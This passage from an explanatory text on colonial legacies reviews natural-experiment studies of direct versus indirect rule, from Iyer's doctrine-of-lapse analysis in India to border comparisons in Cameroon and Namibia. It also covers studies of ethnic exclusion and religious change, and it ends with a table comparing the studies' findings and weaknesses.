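Researchers try to avoid this problem by studying places where something close to chance decided who ruled. A border comparison uses a line that officials drew without much regard for the people living there, so neighbours on either side differ mainly in who ruled them. Shifa's study of chiefs' land powers and Lowes and Montero's study of the Congo's rubber concessions used this method.

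Researchers comparing people on either side of a boundary must decide how far from it to look. People within ten kilometres are the most alike, but a survey may have interviewed too few of them to give a reliable answer. A band of 100 kilometres includes more people, but they have less in common. It also helps to check that rainfall, altitude and other natural conditions do not change suddenly at the boundary. If two things both change there, such as the colonial power and the language of the schools, no choice of distance can separate their effects.

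A border of this kind is an example of a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control sort places into groups more or less by accident. The accident has to make one kind of rule much more likely, though not certain, and it has to affect later life only through that rule. The second condition is harder to check, because an accident can have consequences that nobody recorded.

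### Princes who died without heirs

Iyer sorted areas of India by a chance event, whether a ruler had died without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856. In those years, Lord Dalhousie's doctrine of lapse put a state at risk of annexation if its prince died without one. Iyer left out the areas that Britain had taken before 1848.

| Heirless death, 1848–56 | States | Modern districts | Districts Britain annexed |
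|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| No | 65 | 161 | 18 |

Britain therefore took 80 per cent of the districts where a ruler died heirless and 11 per cent of the others. Four of the eight states escaped, for reasons that included an earlier agreement with the British and a veto from the East India Company's directors. Iyer used the difference to estimate what annexation did. For roads, the calculation works like this:

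1. An heirless death made annexation about 67 percentage points more likely, after allowing for geography.
2. In 1981 and 1991, the share of villages with a road was 13.4 points lower in districts where a ruler had died heirless.
3. Some of these districts had escaped annexation, and Britain had annexed some of the others, so 13.4 points understates the effect. Dividing it by 0.67 gives about 20 points.

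Measured by the same method, annexed districts had fewer villages with middle schools and health centres. In 1991 they also had about 27 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. Their advantage in farming disappeared in these estimates, which supports the idea that Britain had chosen the better land.

The calculation assumes that an heirless death affected villages a century later only by leading to annexation. Iyer tested this with rulers who died heirless between 1858 and 1884, when Britain accepted adopted heirs. Consistent with the assumption, those deaths made no clear difference to roads, clinics or middle schools. But they were associated with fewer primary schools, so the test did not fully support it.

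A more serious concern is that only four states lost their independence because a ruler died without an heir. When Iyer compared districts within the same modern Indian state, the difference in roads shrank from 13.4 points to 2.5. The smaller difference was still statistically significant, but regional differences or later state governments may account for much of the original gap.

Iyer thinks princes governed better partly because they expected to rule for a long time and could lose their thrones for misrule. By contrast, two-thirds of British district officers in 1936 had held their posts for less than a year. Britain deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 princely states she studied, and those states later had no clear advantage over the annexed districts. This suggests that bad princes left lasting damage, but it does not prove that the threat of removal made the other princes govern better.

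The gaps have since become smaller. *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) repeated the comparison with newer censuses. The table shows the share of villages with each service in annexed districts minus the share in princely ones.

| Gap in percentage points | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | −8.7 | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| Primary health subcentre | −4.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
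| Road | −18.9 | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

By 2001 none of these three differences was statistically significant, and Iyer and Weir conclude from this that they were gone. That conclusion is premature for middle schools, where the estimated gap was almost as large as in 1991 but less certain. By 2011 the gaps in middle schools and roads had almost closed. The published version, *The colonial legacy in India* (2025), also reports smaller gaps in poverty, health and educational attainment. Iyer and Weir credit government programmes aimed at places with the fewest services, such as the Minimum Needs Program of the 1970s.

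### Why princely areas could have more schools and more rebels

The political scientist Shivaji Mukherjee (2018) argues that indirect rule left some districts of India with a weak state and deep inequality between ethnic groups, which later helped Maoist insurgents take control. The insurgency is a rural guerrilla war concentrated in the centre and east of the country.

Mukherjee also had to account for Britain choosing which princes to keep. He used the timing of wars between the great powers in Europe, which affected British decisions in India for reasons largely unrelated to conditions in any particular Indian district. When Britain was at war in Europe, it had less to spend on conquest and more reason to sign treaties with princes. The timing of these wars therefore provides a natural experiment, provided that the wars did not also change Indian districts in other lasting ways.

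His main case is Chhattisgarh, a state in central India whose northern and southern parts had been under princes. His chapter *Maoist Insurgency in Chhattisgarh* (2021), on the area that includes the former kingdom of Bastar, describes how princely rule there combined weak government with harsh collection of land revenue. The people of Bastar, many of them from tribal communities, had rebelled against these conditions long before the Maoists arrived.

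Mukherjee criticises Iyer's account, but both findings can be true. Iyer estimated an average effect on public services. A few badly governed princely states could produce a rebellion without changing that average much, and her results show that princes varied widely. A village can also have a school but no police nearby and no secure land for tribal families.

Mukherjee and Iyer also define indirect rule differently. Mukherjee counts areas where the British relied on landlords as indirectly ruled, while Iyer counts them as directly ruled because they belonged to British India. Iyer found that landlord areas had worse public services than other parts of British India, which fits Mukherjee's view that ruling through landlords did lasting harm.

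The link between princely rule and the Maoist insurgency is less settled than the link between annexation and public services. In *Conquest and Conflict*, Verghese and Teitelbaum trace the insurgency to grievances that British colonialism created among low-caste and tribal people. Iyer and Weir also cite studies in which directly ruled areas do better on other measures, including private investment, the position of women and equality of landownership. In India, whether people were better off under a prince therefore depends on the measure.

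### The old border inside Cameroon

Cameroon is an unusually good place to compare the two sides of a colonial border because the line now runs through a single country. Britain and France captured the territory from Germany during the First World War and divided it between them. Britain governed its part as an extension of Nigeria, with Native Authorities, while France placed the chiefs under its own officials. The British Colonial Secretary, Lord Milner, complained that the boundaries "cut across tribal and administrative division". The southern part of the British zone joined the former French territory in 1961.

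In an August 2026 working paper, Gueyap Kounga compared 454 people living within 100 kilometres of the former boundary between British and French Cameroon. Those on the formerly British side were 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to say they trusted traditional leaders somewhat or a lot. The gap was 13 to 20 points at the national borders between former British and French colonies in West Africa. The Cameroonian result is more informative because national borders also separate different post-independence governments.

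Strong chiefdoms also survived on the French side of the Cameroonian line, so abolition alone does not explain why people there trust chiefs less. Gueyap Kounga thinks families passed on the stigma that chiefs had acquired by working for the French. This explanation fits the result, but the survey included no question about why people distrusted their chiefs.

The two sides of the line also inherited different legal traditions, and their schools traditionally taught in different languages, English on one side and French on the other. English-speaking Cameroonians are a minority in a country that French speakers dominate, and they may have turned to chiefs because they distrusted the central government. People who respected chiefs may also have moved across the line, which the survey can't show because it recorded only where people lived at the time.

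The timing of the interviews may also have affected the gap. One of the two survey rounds took place in Cameroon in 2018, after protests in the English-speaking regions had turned into an armed conflict. Gueyap Kounga says researchers need to repeat the comparison with only the earlier round before treating the gap as a colonial legacy.

In *The Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2020), Letsa and Wilfahrt used surveys from 2013 and 2015, before the conflict, and found only mixed evidence that chiefs were stronger on the formerly British side. Their questions covered corruption, approval and contact with chiefs as well as trust, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the difference raises the possibility that the conflict widened the gap in trust.

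### Chiefs, councils or ethnic loyalty?

Letsa and Wilfahrt wanted to explain why households on the British side were richer and had better access to drinking water. Alexander Lee and Kenneth Schultz had found a similar advantage in 2012. Letsa and Wilfahrt tested three explanations:

- **Local institutions.** British rule left more decisions to local communities, so people may have become used to solving problems through councils and associations.
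- **Chiefs.** British support may have left chiefs with enough authority to organise projects such as building a classroom.
- **Ethnic identity.** British officials spent much effort identifying ethnic groups, which may have made their members more willing to help each other.

The evidence of a lasting effect was strongest for local institutions. People in the formerly British part of Cameroon were more likely than those in the formerly French part to act through these institutions and to regard them as legitimate. Local governments have the same formal structure throughout the country, so the law is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for chiefs and ethnic identity was mixed.

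Differences in public services also point to local action. The British side did better on drinking water, which communities help to provide, but not on electricity, which comes mainly from the central government. However, most survey questions about local institutions concerned government councils, so the survey may have missed the work of village associations. Better water might also have led people to trust their council, rather than the reverse.

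If councils matter more than chiefs, high trust in chiefs is a poor explanation for the British side's prosperity. This fits Bolt and colleagues' evidence on how common councils were in British Africa.

### A gap in schooling that did not last

Education at the same border shows that colonial differences are not always permanent. In *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education* (2019), the economist Yannick Dupraz found that the British side gained an advantage under colonial rule. According to Gueyap Kounga, this advantage narrowed after independence and partly reversed.

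Dupraz attributed the change to higher French spending on schools and, after reunification, to a government that favoured the French-speaking side. The British side regained an advantage among people born after 1970, who were more likely to finish secondary school than their peers on the French side. Because later governments also affected schooling, a researcher who studied only one generation could conclude either that British rule had helped or that it had made no difference.

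### Support for democracy in Namibia

The surveys in Sierra Leone showed that high trust in chiefs does not prove that they rule well. In Namibia, research on another colonial dividing line suggests that chiefs' influence may also weaken support for elections.

German officials governed southern Namibia directly but left the north to its traditional leaders, and South Africa kept this division after capturing the colony in 1915. In *Indirect Colonial Rule Undermines Support for Democracy* (2018), Marie Lechler and Lachlan McNamee argued that the location of the boundary between the two systems was partly an accident, because an epidemic of rinderpest, a cattle disease, had stopped the Germans from extending direct control further north in the 1890s.

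Lechler and McNamee found that people on the indirectly ruled side were less likely to support democracy and less likely to vote. They suggested that people living under influential traditional leaders had learned to accept unelected authority. Letsa and Wilfahrt cite their related finding that people in indirectly ruled areas trust and contact traditional leaders more.

The line also separated white-owned farms in much of the south from African communal land in the north, and most of the fighting in Namibia's war of independence took place in the north. Either difference could have affected how people felt about elections. Even so, the result is a reason to interpret the Cameroonian survey cautiously, because the same history could make people both trust their chief and care less about choosing their rulers.

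### Ethnic groups inside and outside government

Indirect rule may have affected civil wars by influencing which ethnic groups held power at independence. Groups that a government excludes seem more likely to rebel, but this is hard to test because a government may share power with the groups it considers most dangerous. If some of them rebel anyway, sharing power will look less effective at preventing rebellion than it is.

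*Who Inherits the State?* (2016), by Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman, compares former British and French colonies. French rule concentrated power around the colonial centre, often near the coast, which put groups far inland at a disadvantage. British rule through local leaders left more of these groups organised well enough to claim a place in government. Distance from the coast therefore reduced a group's chances of sharing power more in French colonies than in British ones.

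They used this difference to estimate the effect of exclusion from government and found that it increased the risk of conflict by more than simple comparisons had suggested. British indirect rule may have prevented some wars by giving inland groups a better chance of being in government. But the study mainly measures what happens when governments exclude people, and indirect rule could encourage conflict in other ways. Gueyap Kounga cites a 2019 study by McNamee which found that indirect rule made ethnicity more important to people.

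Distance from the coast also affects trade, schooling and how easily an army can reach a rebel area. Wucherpfennig and his colleagues must assume that these factors did not influence conflict differently in the French and British empires. This is a strong assumption, because the two empires also built different schools, railways and armies.

### Christianity along colonial borders

Colonial rule may have affected religion as well as politics. *Colonial Rule and Religious Change* (Galindo-Silva, April 2026) studied 26 ethnic homelands that colonial borders had divided between Britain and either France or Portugal. The Christian share of the population was about 17 percentage points lower on the British side.

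The number of mission stations did not change noticeably at these borders, so a shortage of missionaries probably does not explain the gap. Britain also kept powerful chiefs in office, and they may have resisted the new religion. If so, the gap should be larger among peoples who had centralised governments before colonial rule, but Galindo-Silva found no clear difference between them and other peoples.

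The gap was larger among peoples divided into hereditary classes that did not intermarry. Galindo-Silva argues that French and Portuguese rule broke down these divisions and made Christianity, which was open to everyone, more attractive. British rule preserved more of the old social order and the religions connected with it. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because the study does not measure how far each empire changed these class divisions.

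The size of the gap is also uncertain. It fell to about 11 points after Galindo-Silva allowed for geography and climate, and to between 6 and 9 points with a different statistical method. The religious data come from the Joshua Project, a Christian missionary database that often relies on rough estimates. Galindo-Silva counts everyone who is not Christian as having kept a traditional religion. That would include Muslims, though Galindo-Silva argues that Islam played a minor role in these homelands.

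### The studies side by side

In the table, "British side" and "French side" refer to the colonial power that once ruled the area.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer | Indian states where rulers did or did not die heirless, 1848–56 | Schools, clinics and roads | Better in princely areas in 1981 and 1991; most gaps later closed | Only four states annexed after heirless deaths |
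| Mukherjee | Indian districts under different kinds of rule | Maoist control | More likely after some kinds of indirect rule | Other studies disagree about the cause |
| Gueyap Kounga | Either side of Cameroon's old colonial line | Trust in traditional leaders | 22–26 points higher on the British side | Language, law and politics also change; some interviews during a conflict |
| Letsa and Wilfahrt | The same line in Cameroon | Local institutions, chiefs and ethnic identity | Local institutions stronger on the British side; otherwise mixed | Questions mostly about government councils |
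| Dupraz | The same line, across generations | Schooling | Early British advantage disappeared, then partly returned | Later governments also affected schools |
| Lechler and McNamee | Either side of Namibia's line between direct and indirect rule | Support for democracy and voting | Lower under indirect rule | Land ownership and experience of war also differed |
| Wucherpfennig and colleagues | Ethnic groups in former British and French colonies | Ethnic conflict | Exclusion raises the risk; inland groups had a better chance of inclusion after British rule | Distance from the coast may affect conflict in other ways |
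| Galindo-Silva | Divided homelands at eight colonial borders | Christian share of the population | About 17 points lower on the British side | Rough religious data and a small sample |
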